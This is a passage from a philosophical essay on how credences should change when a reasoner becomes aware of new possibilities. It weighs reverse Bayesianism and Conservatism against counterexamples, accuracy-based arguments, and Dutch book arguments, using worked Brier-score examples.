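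If you could choose the correspondence freely, the rule would exclude very little. In Pettigrew's case, you could let the old "liberal" correspond to "classical liberal" alone. The three old hypotheses would then go from 1/3 each to 1/4 each, with their ratios intact, and "ordoliberal" would count as an addition. Romanovskiy rejects the same move in his quiz-show cases because it redescribes an obvious refinement as an expansion only to save the rule. The film example is even harder for this defence, because "thriller" and "comedy" have obvious counterparts after you think about language, yet the ratio between them changes.

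### Attitudes you already had

Mahtani instead concludes from her cases that you already had an attitude to the other tenant before the possibility occurred to you, and that a model containing only your conscious credences leaves out what should guide the change.

To show this, Mahtani has you run the kitchen tap while the singer is in the shower. The singer shouts to the landlord, complaining about the disrupted water on behalf of "Bob and I", his tenants. If this is your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, you are only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed in this small flat with close friends who tell you everything, you are astonished. You hadn't thought of the possibility of another tenant in either version. Mahtani says your reactions differ because you were disposed to treat it as likely in the first version and unlikely in the second.

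We might describe this disposition as a credence that you weren't conscious of, or as some other attitude. If it was a credence, conditionalization can explain much of how your credences respond. Perhaps something in the singer's tone made you think of another tenant. Your earlier credence in "a tenant" was higher given that tone than without it, so your credence rises when you hear the tone. If you thought of Stonehenge because you saw a different coin with that design, your earlier credence in tails was the same with or without the sighting, so your credence in tails doesn't change.

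This explains why two cases with the same conscious credences could require different responses, but it works less well as a rule for awareness growth. Mahtani admits that possibilities sometimes just occur to people, with no new evidence to condition on, and she regards credence changes that come from thinking alone as a general challenge for Bayesians. She also sets aside radically new concepts, which might include special relativity. Your surprise may also have another explanation. You knew that the accommodation looked communal, or that your friends told you everything, and those beliefs might have produced the surprise once the possibility came up, without any earlier attitude to the other tenant.

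### Adding a learning step

Another defence divides the change in your credences into two steps. First, you become aware of the new proposition and keep the old ratios. Then you learn something, which changes the ratios. Romanovskiy credits this defence to *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley 2022), a reply to critics of Bradley's book. Steele and Stefánsson see a similar idea in earlier work by Hill.

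In the film example, suppose you still think that a film with easy language has a 3/4 chance of being a thriller and one with difficult language a 1/4 chance. If the first step keeps your credence in "thriller" at 1/2, it must set your credence in easy language to exactly 1/2. In the second step, you raise your credence in easy language to 4/5, which raises your credence in "thriller" to 13/20. This step is an instance of Jeffrey conditionalization, which extends conditionalization to cases where experience changes your credence in something without making you certain of it.

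The arithmetic works, but you learned nothing between the two steps, since you already had your opinion of the owner. You never thought easy and difficult language were equally likely, and the 1/2 is there only to make the rule work. This is why Steele and Stefánsson call the second step "odd" and "spontaneous" and say it would be hard to rationalise. Mahtani notes a further problem in the shower case. If the first step gives the other tenant a credence of 0, the second can't be conditionalization, which never raises a credence from 0.

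Romanovskiy is more sympathetic and thinks that positing a second step would be reasonable if someone could say how it works. But he doubts that a single account would fit all the ways new concepts affect old credences. Without such an account, the defence makes the ratio rule compatible with almost any credences, because you could preserve the ratios in the first step and then adopt any you liked in the second.

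Hill's own examples also make the first step look less secure. An air-traffic controller believes that a flight is at a certain position, then pays no attention to it for ten minutes. When a colleague mentions the flight, he no longer believes it is there. A doctor who was once an expert on a disease recalls which drug he used to favour, but no longer trusts that opinion enough to prescribe it. Hill argues that neither has received new information. The controller may have known the time all along, so he needn't have learned how much time had passed. If a change of awareness can rationally alter beliefs, there is no reason to assume that the first step leaves the ratios unchanged. But both people are returning to a familiar question, not meeting a new hypothesis, and Hill grants that someone could say their beliefs had changed before anyone reminded them.

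Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers an exact version of the two steps for cases where there really is something to learn. A patient has one of three diseases, with credences of 1/2 in A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He couldn't have conditioned on this information beforehand, because he had no credence in C2. Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, requires his final credences to be ones that he could have reached by extending his old credences to the variants and then conditionalizing:

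| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extending | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

The ratio of A to B stays at 2:1, because the information rules out no part of either. The ratio of A to C rises from 2:1 to 4:1, because the information rules out part of C. The rule doesn't determine how the patient should divide C between its variants, so his final credence in A can be anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

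Piermont shows that the rule can become very weak. Suppose you learn for certain that the language of tonight's film is easy. Every kind of film you had considered has an easy version and a difficult one, so what you learn eliminates part of each old possibility. The rule then allows any credences in "thriller" and "comedy", as long as anything that had credence 0 keeps it. Piermont compares this kind of learning to a paradigm shift.

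So awareness growth that comes with information can change your old credences in a way a Bayesian can accept. But when you rule nothing out, extended Bayesianism requires all your old credences to stay the same, which is Conservatism. You ruled nothing out in the film example or in Pettigrew's, so both are also counterexamples to Piermont's rule. The rule also treats your old and new propositions as coarser and finer descriptions of the same space of states, so it covers refinement but not expansion.

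### The rule as a warning sign

Romanovskiy accepts that the ratio rule has exceptions but keeps it as one step in a wider procedure. When awareness grows and nothing seems to disturb the old ratios, you preserve them. If you depart from them, you take this as a sign that you set the problem up badly, and you start again with new priors and perhaps new propositions. This is his answer to Teller's question of when to start from scratch.

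How the rule fails is supposed to guide the repair. In the Offa question, Jill had the right method but the wrong lengths, so she can keep her propositions and adopt the new figures as her priors. In the Rapallo question, she has changed her method, from counting years to thinking about international cooperation. Romanovskiy thinks she should look further, for example at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and the founding of the United Nations, before she settles on any credences.

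This seems a sensible way to use the rule, but it doesn't tell you when a departure from the old ratios is justified. Someone who hears the word "leftist" and, for no reason, becomes more confident that Jan is a liberal also departs from her old ratios. Under Romanovskiy's procedure, she would have to reconsider her priors, just as Jill does. Whether she may keep her new opinion depends on whether she has a reason for it, which the ratio rule can't determine.

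### What the exceptions leave open

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that you need not hold any aspect of your credence function fixed when your awareness grows. The counterexamples show only that every fixed-ratio rule has exceptions. In each case, the person has a reason to change the ratio. Either the new proposition is relevant to the old ones, or her old credences rested on an incomplete list or a mistaken estimate. None of the cases supports raising one's credence in "liberal" from 3/12 to 7/12 for no reason.

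Steele and Stefánsson also argue formally for their doubt that we can separate the affected credences from the unaffected ones. In their model, each possibility specifies whether every basic proposition you are aware of is true or false, so adding one proposition replaces all your possibilities. But the same replacement happens when the difficulty of a film's language has no bearing on whether it is French or German, and they accept that the ratio should stay the same there. So replacing the possibilities can't be enough to free you from your old credences.

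In the coin case, you would be wrong to lower your credence in heads, which even suggests a norm beyond coherence. But that norm need not link your old credences to your new ones. You still know that the coin is fair, and a requirement to match your credences to known chances would give you the same credence in heads even if you had never had one before.

In a later talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality puts surprisingly strict constraints on how you may expect to respond to awareness growth you anticipate, even though it puts hardly any on how you respond when it happens.

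## Arguments from expected accuracy

The counterexamples to the ratio rule rest on judgements about particular cases. Someone who doesn't share those judgements might look for a more general argument, and the arguments for conditionalization are the obvious place to start. Pettigrew works out what six of them would require when your awareness grows but your evidence doesn't.

In four of the six arguments, you use your old credences to estimate how well you would do with various new ones, and you choose the new ones with the best estimate. Two of these four measure how well you do by the accuracy of your credences, and two by the results of the decisions you base on them. The philosopher Brett Topey describes this style of argument as an attempt to convince a person that following a norm is best by her own lights. In the other two arguments, one of which comes from *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument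 for Conditionalization*, you look for credences that leave you worse off however the world turns out, without using expectations.

### Measuring accuracy

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and its ideal value (1 or 0) and adding up the results.

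Your original credences about Jan were 3/12 liberal, 2/12 centrist and 7/12 conservative. If she is in fact a conservative, your penalty is

(0 − 3/12)² + (0 − 2/12)² + (1 − 7/12)² = 38/144, or about 0.264.

The penalty is 0.931 if she is a liberal and 1.097 if she is a centrist. Weighting each possible penalty by your credence that you will receive it gives an expected penalty of 0.569.

You can also work out the expected penalty for credences that you don't hold. Suppose your credence that it will rain is p, and you wonder how you would do with a credence of x instead. By your own credence, the expected penalty is

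p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on x, and the second is smallest when x equals p. So whatever your credence in rain is, you expect a lower penalty from it than from any other credence. If your credence is 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.21 from keeping it and 0.30 from becoming certain of rain. For a list of rival hypotheses like the ones about Jan, you likewise expect a higher penalty from any set of credences other than your own, and the gap is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets.

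A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if it has this property for all coherent credences. Not every plausible measure does. Suppose you added up the differences without squaring them. With credence 0.7 in rain, you would then expect a penalty of 0.42 from your own credence and only 0.30 from certainty that it will rain, so you would have a reason to become certain without any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a worse example. If you give 1/3 to each of three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, the unsquared penalty is 4/3 whichever one is true. If you give 0 to all three, the penalty is 1. By this measure, you would be sure to do better by rejecting every hypothesis, though you know that one of them is true.

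*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) presents James Joyce's general argument that measures of accuracy should be strictly proper. If a measure is not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent credences will expect a different set to do at least as well. She could then rationally switch, so her own credences can't be the only rational response to her evidence. But Joyce says that every set of coherent credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument, and Pettigrew has defended it.

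Joyce's premise is weaker than Uniqueness, though the two sound similar. A permissivist can agree that some evidence, such as being told the exact chances, permits only one set of credences. She only has to deny that all evidence does.

Ben Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, gives a more practical defence, which measures a credence by how well you would do if you used it to make decisions. This also leads to strictly proper measures, but Levinstein has found a problem for them. The accuracy of your credences about a person's well-being matters more if you meet and fall in love with them than if you never meet. If we let a proposition's importance depend on how the world turns out in this way, the resulting measure is no longer strictly proper. The arguments below assume that importance doesn't vary like this.

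### Planning how to respond to evidence

Peter Brown's 1976 argument for conditionalization is about updating plans, which give you a set of credences to adopt for each thing you might learn. As Pettigrew presents the argument, you know in advance what you might learn, and exactly one of these possibilities will turn out to be true. In Jan's case, you might be about to learn whether she is a conservative.

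Brown then supposes that after updating you will make a decision, choosing whatever has the highest expected utility by your new credences. This lets you work out how a plan would turn out in each possibility. If Jan is a liberal, you will learn that she isn't a conservative, adopt the credences in your plan, make the choice they favour, and get the utility that choice has if she is a liberal. The plan's expected utility is the sum of the results for all the possibilities, each weighted by your old credence in that possibility.

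Suppose you will choose between two free tickets, one that pays 1 if Jan is a liberal and one that pays 1 if she is a centrist. If you plan to conditionalize, then on learning that she isn't a conservative you will have credence 3/5 in liberal and take the first ticket, which is worth 3/12 by your old credences. If you plan to move to 1/5 liberal and 4/5 centrist, you will take the second ticket, which is worth 2/12 by those credences.

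A plan closer to conditionalization might lead you to choose the same ticket, but it would do worse in some other decision. Suppose you plan to move to 11/20 liberal and 9/20 centrist, and someone offers you a ticket that costs 23 and pays 40 if Jan is a liberal. With credence 11/20, you would value the ticket at 22 and refuse it. With credence 3/5, you would value it at 24 and buy it. By your old credences, the plan to buy it has an expected gain of 3/12 × 17 − 2/12 × 23 = 5/12, so conditionalizing is the better plan. Brown shows that, in general, conditionalizing plans are never worse than any other plan in any decision, and that every other plan does worse in some decision.

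In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) replaced the decision with accuracy. They wanted to show directly that conditionalization leads to epistemically good outcomes, which they thought earlier justifications had not done. I calculated the expected Brier penalties below for three plans, using your old credences. Under the first two plans, you also become certain that Jan is a conservative if you learn this.

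| What you plan to do if Jan isn't a conservative | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Conditionalize: 3/5 liberal, 2/5 centrist | 0.200 |
| Move to 1/5 liberal, 4/5 centrist | 0.333 |
| Ignore whatever you learn and keep your old credences | 0.569 |

We can see why conditionalization wins if we group the old possibilities by what you would learn in each. "Liberal" and "centrist" form one group, because in both you would learn that Jan isn't a conservative. Within this group, your old credences are in the ratio 3 to 2, and so are your conditional credences of 3/5 and 2/5, so both rank responses within the group the same way. By the conditional credences, no response does better than adopting those credences, because the measure is strictly proper. The same reasoning applies to every other group, and to every other measure that makes coherent credences "immodest", the term *Accuracy-based argument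 for Conditionalization* (2013) uses for strict propriety.

Both arguments establish only that you should plan to conditionalize. To conclude that you should actually conditionalize, you need a principle that Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence: if you intend to do something when a certain event happens, and you get no reason to change your mind, you should do it when the time comes. Paul doubts that this holds in general, while Michael Bratman defends it on the ground that agents want to govern themselves.

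The arguments also assume that, after learning something, you know what you have learned. Zendejas Medina notes in *Just as Planned* that Greaves and Wallace's argument seems to rule out being rationally uncertain about what your evidence is, though many philosophers think such uncertainty is possible. So the planning arguments are open to doubt even when your awareness stays the same.

### Planning for a concept you don't have

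You can list the things you might learn about Jan before you learn any of them, but you can't do this for concepts, because you need the concept of a leftist to ask how you would respond to acquiring it. So it isn't clear what an updating plan for awareness growth could be.

Pettigrew suggests two ways to make sense of a plan for responding to a hypothesis you have never thought of. The first is to treat the plan as a disposition, which you can have without having thought of what would trigger it, just as you can be disposed to jump at a noise you have never imagined. Before you heard of leftists, you might, without knowing it, have been disposed to take credence from your other hypotheses in proportion, or to divide your credence evenly again.

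This makes plans possible, but it weakens the step from planning to acting. Diachronic Continence is about intentions, and there's something wrong with forming an intention and then ignoring it for no reason. But there doesn't seem to be anything wrong with failing to act on a disposition you never chose and didn't know you had.

The second way is to treat plans as a tool for assessing people from the outside, so that you don't need to have any plan yourself. You responded rationally to the new concept if some plan would have led you to the credences you now have and would have been rational for you to adopt, had you been able to. But if you had been able to adopt a plan for the concept of a leftist, you would already have had the concept, and your other credences might have been different as well. So we still need to know which credences to use when we ask whether the plan would have been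 rational.

Pettigrew thinks a plan makes sense on either reading, but that the arguments fail at a later step. To work out a plan's expected accuracy, you need to know how accurate it would make you in each of your old possibilities. You knew this in the evidence case because Jan's being a liberal determined what you would learn, but it doesn't determine which concepts will occur to you.

For example, suppose you are disposed to divide your credence evenly if you think of leftists, and to keep your old credences if you think of the distinction between libertarians and authoritarians. If Jan is a liberal, your penalty, counting only the three original propositions, is 0.688 if you think of leftists and 0.931 if you think of the other distinction, so there is no single penalty to multiply by your credence of 3/12 that she is a liberal.

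You could solve this by splitting "Jan is a liberal" into "Jan is a liberal and I will think of leftists", "Jan is a liberal and I will think of libertarians", and so on, but you would already need these concepts to have credences in those propositions. You might still have had a credence that some new category would occur to you, but that wouldn't help, because how accurate you end up depends on which category it is.

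So no plan for awareness growth has an expected accuracy, and for the same reason none has an expected utility. Pettigrew concludes that if the planning arguments establish anything here, they establish Anything Goes, the view that your old credences place no constraint on your new ones. I would conclude only that the arguments give no reason to prefer one response to another. That isn't a reason to think all responses are equally good, and another argument could still rule some out.

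### Filling the gap with an extended prior

Alejandro Pérez Carballo suggested to Pettigrew that someone else could calculate expected accuracy for you. You don't have credences about how your awareness will grow, but an assessor can take your old credences and add the missing ones, as long as the result is coherent and agrees with you about everything you had a credence in.

This does produce a norm, Conservatism. In Pettigrew's ordoliberal case, you start with credence 1/3 each in Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative. An assessor might extend your credences by giving 1/6 to each kind of liberal, or 1/12 to ordoliberals and 3/12 to classical liberals. You learn nothing about Jan when you discover the distinction, so the assessor treats the discovery like learning a tautology. The planning argument then implies that you should end up with exactly the credences you started with, as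 extended. Assessors will disagree about how to divide the 1/3 between the two kinds of liberal, but they will all tell you to keep 1/3 in "liberal", as Conservatism requires.

Pettigrew rejects the argument because it begs the question. An assessor who started from 1/4 in each of the four categories would, by the same reasoning, recommend 1/4 in each. We get Conservatism only if we exclude her, and the reason for excluding her is that she disagrees with your old credences. But the dispute is about whether your old credences should still count after you discover the distinction. If we include every coherent assessor, we get Anything Goes, since every coherent response has an assessor who recommends it.

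The argument also assumes that thinking of the distinction tells you nothing about Jan. Suppose an assessor agrees with your old credences of 1/3 each, but believes that you're more likely to think of ordoliberals if Jan is a liberal, perhaps because something she said would bring them to mind. Say the chance is 1/2 if Jan is a liberal and 1/4 if she isn't. When you think of ordoliberals, the assessor conditionalizes on this and reaches 1/2 in "liberal" and 1/4 in each of the others, which are credences that Conservatism was supposed to forbid. So agreeing with your old credences is enough to get Conservatism only if your thinking of the new concept is no evidence about the old hypotheses. It's fair to assume this when the example says that you learn nothing, but it's often false of real discoveries.

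The argument gives an even worse result for expansion. Your credences in liberal, centrist and conservative already add up to 1, so every assessor will tell you to give "leftist" 0, the same mistake the food inspector made.

### Gallow's direct argument

Dmitri Gallow's 2019 argument for conditionalization doesn't rely on plans. It improves on an earlier argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew. Gallow proposes that evidence changes what you care about. With no evidence, you care about your accuracy in every possibility. Once you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, you no longer care how accurate your credences would be if she were one. So you set the penalty for inaccuracy to 0 in that possibility, whatever your credences are, and leave the other penalties unchanged.

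After learning the evidence, you use your old credences to choose new ones. Keeping 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 has an expected penalty of 0.416, while moving to 3/5, 2/5 and 0 has an expected penalty of 0.200, the lowest possible. In general, conditionalizing gives the best credences by this standard.

The argument doesn't require a list of what you might learn, because you apply it after you have learned it. It doesn't require Diachronic Continence either. It is therefore better suited to awareness growth, where you can't make such a list and may never have had a plan. Once you have the new concept, you ask which new credences have the highest expected accuracy according to your old ones.

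The ordoliberal case raises a smaller version of the earlier problem. Your new credences cover four possibilities and your old ones cover three. Suppose you consider assigning 1/12 to ordoliberal, 3/12 to classical liberal and 1/3 to each of the others. If Jan is a liberal, your penalty will be 1.125 if she is an ordoliberal and 0.792 if she is a classical liberal. Your old credences don't determine how to weight these two figures.

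But Pettigrew uses your old credences to assess your new credences in just the three old propositions. You have learned no evidence, so you still care about accuracy in all three possibilities, and you measure it the same way as before. Since that measure is strictly proper, your old credences maximize expected accuracy, calculated with those same credences. So by Gallow's argument, you should keep 1/3 in each of liberal, centrist and conservative, and divide the first 1/3 between the two kinds of liberal however you like. This is Conservatism again, but this time the argument uses only credences you already had.

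Pettigrew thinks Gallow's argument rules out too much, because 1/4 in each of the four categories also seems to be a rational response. The film example from Steele and Stefánsson is a harder case for the argument. In that example, thinking about how difficult the language might be leads you to raise your credence in "thriller" from 1/2 to 13/20. By your old credences, the change raises your expected penalty from 0.500 to 0.545, so Gallow's argument forbids it. But you have a good reason for the change, and your old credences don't reflect that reason because they didn't cover the difficulty of the language.

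### The ordoliberal case in numbers

It helps to calculate the expected penalties for the ordoliberal case from both sides. (This is my calculation, and it counts only the three old propositions.)

If you keep 1/3 in each, your penalty will be (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667, whatever Jan's politics are. If you divide your credence evenly among the four categories, you will have 1/2 in "liberal" and 1/4 in each of the other two. Your penalty will then be 0.375 if she is a liberal and 0.875 if she isn't. To get the expected penalties, you need to weight these figures by some credences, and you could use either the old ones or the new ones:

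| Credences you use to judge | Keep 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Move to 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| New: 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.625 |

You should keep your old credences if you calculate expected accuracy with them, and move to the new ones if you calculate it with those. Under the Brier score, the gap in both rows is about 0.042, the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of credences. Another strictly proper measure might give unequal gaps, but by definition it would still favour the old credences in the first row and the new ones in the second.

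Counting all four new categories doesn't break the tie, because your old and new credences still favor different options. In this case you can calculate the expected penalties even with your old credences, if you split the 1/3 in "liberal" evenly, because your penalty is then the same for both kinds of liberal. By your old credences, keeping 1/3 in "liberal" has an expected penalty of 0.722, and moving to 1/4 in each category has one of 0.750. By your new credences, keeping 1/3 in "liberal" has an expected penalty of 0.778, and moving to 1/4 in each category still has one of 0.750.

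So accuracy alone doesn't determine which credences you should have. If you should judge expected accuracy by your old credences, you should keep them. But an accuracy argument for Conservatism also needs the premise that you should still judge by your old credences after the discovery, and nothing about accuracy supports that premise.

The same is true of conditionalization. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative and move to 1/5 liberal and 4/5 centrist, your new credences will also do best by their own standard. So Gallow's argument always relies on your old credences keeping their authority. But this seems less problematic in the case of evidence. When you set your old credences, you had already considered the possibility that Jan wasn't a conservative, and they included a view about what followed if she wasn't. In the ordoliberal case, you hadn't considered that there might be two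 kinds of liberal, and you might now think that you would have set your credences differently if you had.

### The practical version

The practical version of Gallow's argument replaces accuracy with the utility of your decisions. After learning that Jan isn't a conservative, you no longer care how your choices would have turned out if she were one. By your old credences, conditionalizing then has the highest expected utility in every decision, and any other response does worse in at least one.

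The result is the same for awareness growth. Suppose that after you discover the two kinds of liberal, someone offers you a ticket that costs 40 and pays 100 if Jan is a liberal. You refuse it if you have kept your credence of 1/3 in "liberal", and buy it if you have moved to 1/2. By your old credences, buying the ticket has an expected loss of about 6.7, so you would do better to keep them, while by your new credences it has an expected gain of 10, so you would do better to have moved. The possibility of betting doesn't help you choose between the two, because the bet's expected value depends on which credences you use.

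This isn't surprising given Levinstein's defence of strictly proper measures. If accuracy summarises how well your credences would serve you across many decisions, the accuracy argument and the practical argument are two forms of the same argument.

### Comparing different agendas

It is difficult to compare your accuracy before and after you gain a new concept, because the number of propositions changes. Suppose you have credence 1/2 in a proposition and 1/2 in its negation. Your total Brier penalty is 0.5. If you had no opinion about the negation, it would be 0.25. So by this standard you could become more accurate just by having fewer opinions.

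You could use the average penalty instead of the total. In this example the average is 0.25 whether or not you have an opinion about the negation, so dropping that opinion no longer helps. But if you gave up both opinions and kept only your certainty in a tautology, your average penalty would be 0, so you would do best to have no interesting opinions.

Jennifer Carr, who first investigated this problem, noticed that it resembles one in population ethics, where philosophers disagree about whether to judge a population by total or average well-being. Pettigrew has since proved an impossibility result like those in population ethics. Until someone solves this problem, comparisons make sense only over a fixed set of propositions, as in the table for the ordoliberal case.

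### Why expansion is different

In an expansion, Gallow's argument doesn't even support Conservatism. To find the expected penalty of some new credences, you weight the penalty in each possibility by your old credence in it. But you had no old credence in "leftist", so you have no weight for the penalty you would receive if Jan is a leftist. Pettigrew concludes that, in cases like this, the argument supports nothing stronger than Anything Goes.

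You could do the calculation by treating the missing credence as 0, but you never judged that Jan couldn't be a leftist, so you have no reason to ignore how inaccurate you would be if she were. With the missing credence set to 0, keeping 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 would have an expected penalty of 0.569, and giving 1/4 to "leftist" while preserving the old ratios would have one of 0.659. The calculation would therefore favor giving "leftist" no credence.

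Reverse Bayesianism doesn't follow from any of these arguments. The only rule any of them supports is Conservatism. A defender of fixed ratios could try to adapt Gallow's argument by assessing only your new credences conditional on Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Your old credences cover those three possibilities, so you can use them to calculate the expected penalties. Strict propriety then implies that these new conditional credences should equal your old credences. This rule is Awareness Rigidity, and it keeps the ratios fixed.

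This version gives the right result for Jan, and it lets you give "leftist" any credence below 1. But its defenders have to explain why you should assess your conditional credences instead of the credences you will actually have. The natural explanation is that your old credences were opinions about Jan on the supposition that she belonged to one of the three categories. But you didn't suppose this when you formed them, because you thought there were only three categories. Reinterpreting your old credences as conditional after the discovery assumes that your comparative opinions should survive it, which is what the argument was meant to show.

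## Arguments from sure loss and accuracy dominance

To calculate expected accuracy, you weight the possibilities by your credences, but your credences before and after a discovery give different weights. Two of the six arguments that Pettigrew examines avoid this problem because they depend on whether a plan for changing your credences would leave you worse off in every possibility. One measures this in money and the other in accuracy, and both support the same norm.

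### Old credences as a mixture

Pettigrew calls the norm the Weak Reflection Principle. Take every credence function that your plan might lead you to adopt, and consider only what each one assigns to the propositions already on your agenda. Call these functions r₁ to rₙ. Your present credences should be a mixture of them, which is a weighted average. There must be weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative, that add up to 1 and satisfy

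c(X) = λ₁r₁(X) + … + λₙrₙ(X)

for every X on your old agenda. You have to use the same weights for every proposition, but they can be any weights you like. They don't have to match how likely you think you are to end up with each function.

Conditionalization follows if you also plan to become certain of whatever you learn. Suppose you are about to find out whether Jan is a conservative, and your credences are 3/12 liberal, 2/12 centrist and 7/12 conservative. You plan to end up certain either that she is a conservative or that she isn't. Your present credence of 7/12 in "conservative" must be the weighted average of 1 and 0, so the weights are 7/12 and 5/12. Your present credence of 3/12 in "liberal" must then be 5/12 of the credence you plan to give "liberal" if she isn't a conservative. That planned credence must therefore be 3/5, as conditionalization requires.

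### Why it should be a mixture

The betting argument descends from David Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* (2010), which he wrote in 1972 as a course handout because he couldn't find the argument in print. Suppose your credence that Jan is on the left is 1/2, and your plan will raise it to at least 7/12 whatever happens. You sell a bookmaker a ticket for £6 that pays £12 if she is on the left. Later you buy the ticket back for at least £7. You lose at least £1 whether or not Jan is on the left. If your plan might instead raise or lower your credence, the bookmaker doesn't know whether to start by buying or by selling.

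With several propositions, a bookmaker can exploit you even if each old credence lies between its possible successors. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, gives an example in which your credences are 0.3 in X and 0.6 in Y, and you will later have either 0 in both or 1 in both. No single weighting of these two possible futures gives both 0.3 and 0.6. The bookmaker sells you a £10 ticket on Y for £6 and buys a £10 ticket on X from you for £3. Later you will value the two tickets equally, so you will trade the Y ticket for the X ticket at no cost, and you will have lost £3.

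Pettigrew proves that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from you whenever your old credences are not a mixture of your possible new ones. In that case, some combination of tickets is worth more by your old credences than by any of the new ones, so the bookmaker can sell it to you and buy it back for less after your credences change. When your old credences are a mixture, he can't guarantee a profit. We can treat the mixture's weights as the chances of your ending up with each set of new credences. Every bet you accept has a positive expected gain by the credences you have when you accept it, so your average gain over all the outcomes is also positive, which would be impossible if you lost in every outcome.

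R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew gave the accuracy argument, and Michael Nielsen later corrected and improved it. Suppose your old credences are not a mixture of your possible new ones. Then you could replace your old credences and each possible new set with alternatives that would have been more accurate in total, whatever the truth is and whichever new set you adopt. If your old credences are a mixture, no such alternatives exist. The argument assumes that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper and that your total accuracy is the sum of the accuracy of your individual credences.

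Both arguments suit awareness growth because they need only the old propositions. For example, you can ask how your plan might change your credence in "liberal" without having a credence in "leftist".

### How little the principle rules out

Pettigrew's own example shows how weak the principle is. You have credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that she is on the right. You might come to distinguish socialists from communists, or social conservatives from fiscal conservatives. Your plan is as follows:

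| What you come to think of | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists (3/12) and communists (2/12) | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Social conservatives (2/12) and fiscal conservatives (3/12) | 7/12 | 5/12 |

Discovering two ways of being on the left seems to give you no reason to think that Jan is probably on the right. But your plan satisfies the principle, because the average of 5/12 and 7/12 is 1/2. Pettigrew calls the principle slightly toothless, since it allows a strange response to one discovery as long as a strange response to another balances it.

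The balancing response can also be mild. Suppose you divide your credence equally among Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and you plan to become certain that Jan is a liberal if you hear the word "ordoliberal". By my calculation, you satisfy the principle if some other discovery would change your credences to 7/27 for liberal, 10/27 for centrist and 10/27 for conservative. The weights are 1/10 for certainty and 9/10 for the other response.

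According to *Superconditioning* (2024), which builds on work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, a shift from one set of credences to several possible successors satisfies a generalized reflection principle exactly when we can represent it as conditionalization in a larger space of possibilities. This helps to explain why the principle is so permissive. In the left-right case, we could give a credence of 5/24 to "Jan is on the left and I will think of socialists", 7/24 to "Jan is on the right and I will think of socialists", and the reverse for the other discovery. Conditionalizing on the thought of socialists then takes "left" from 1/2 to 5/12. Your plan therefore looks like that of someone who regards thinking of socialists as evidence that Jan is on the right. But the added propositions are formal devices that you may never have considered. If you have no credence about what you will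 think of, this representation gives you no reason to follow the plan.

The principle becomes weaker still if you don't have a plan and we ask only whether some rational plan would have led to your response. If your awareness could have grown in more than one way, we can always add a balancing response to a discovery you didn't make. Pettigrew concludes that, on this reading of plans, the principle doesn't constrain what you actually do.

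### When only one discovery is possible

If your awareness can grow in only one way, the principle reduces to Conservatism. A mixture of one credence function is just that function, so if you are bound to think of ordoliberals, and nothing else can happen, your new credences in the old propositions must equal your old ones. (This check and the one for expansion below are mine.)

You have credence 1/3 in "liberal", so you sell a bookmaker a £2 ticket that pays £6 if Jan is a liberal. Then you discover the distinction between ordoliberals and classical liberals and move to credence 1/4 in each of the four resulting categories. Your credence in "liberal" is now 1/2, so you buy the ticket back for £3 and lose £1 whatever Jan's politics.

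| | Jan is a liberal | Jan is not a liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ticket | £2 − £6 = −£4 | £2 |
| Buying it back | £6 − £3 = £3 | −£3 |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 |

The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. Under the Brier score, and counting only the three old propositions, your total penalty for the two times is 1.042 if Jan is a liberal and 1.542 if she isn't. If you had held the average of your two sets of credences at both times (5/12 liberal, 7/24 centrist, 7/24 conservative), your total penalty would have been 1.021 or 1.521, which is 0.021 lower either way. But this compares your credences across both times, and by the time you think of ordoliberals, you can no longer change your earlier credences.

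The principle's requirements depend heavily on which possibilities we count. Suppose you might also go on without thinking of anything new, in which case you would keep your old credences. Your old credences are then trivially a mixture, with a weight of 1 on that outcome and 0 on all others, whatever you plan to do about ordoliberals. If we count this possibility, the principle therefore leads to Anything Goes instead of Conservatism.

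Pettigrew also states a stronger principle that requires every weight to be above 0. This restores Conservatism in my example, because mixing your old credences with any different ones gives you something other than your old credences. He supports the stronger principle with a betting argument that treats risking a loss with no chance of a gain as a flaw. In the example, you buy the ticket back for the original £2 if nothing new occurs to you, and for £3 if you think of ordoliberals, so you might lose £1 and can't gain. He notes that the accuracy argument doesn't extend to the stronger principle.

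### Who has to foresee the loss

A sure loss looks like a sign of irrationality because you seem to bring it on yourself, not through bad luck. In Lewis's argument, the bookmaker doesn't need to know more than you do, because he needs your plan and the list of things you might learn, and you have both.

The £6 ticket is different because the bookmaker needs to know, when he buys it from you, that you will think of ordoliberals and that this will make you more confident that Jan is a liberal. You can't know this without already having the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises the question of whether a loss counts as sure only if the agent could foresee it. If so, you don't face a sure loss here.

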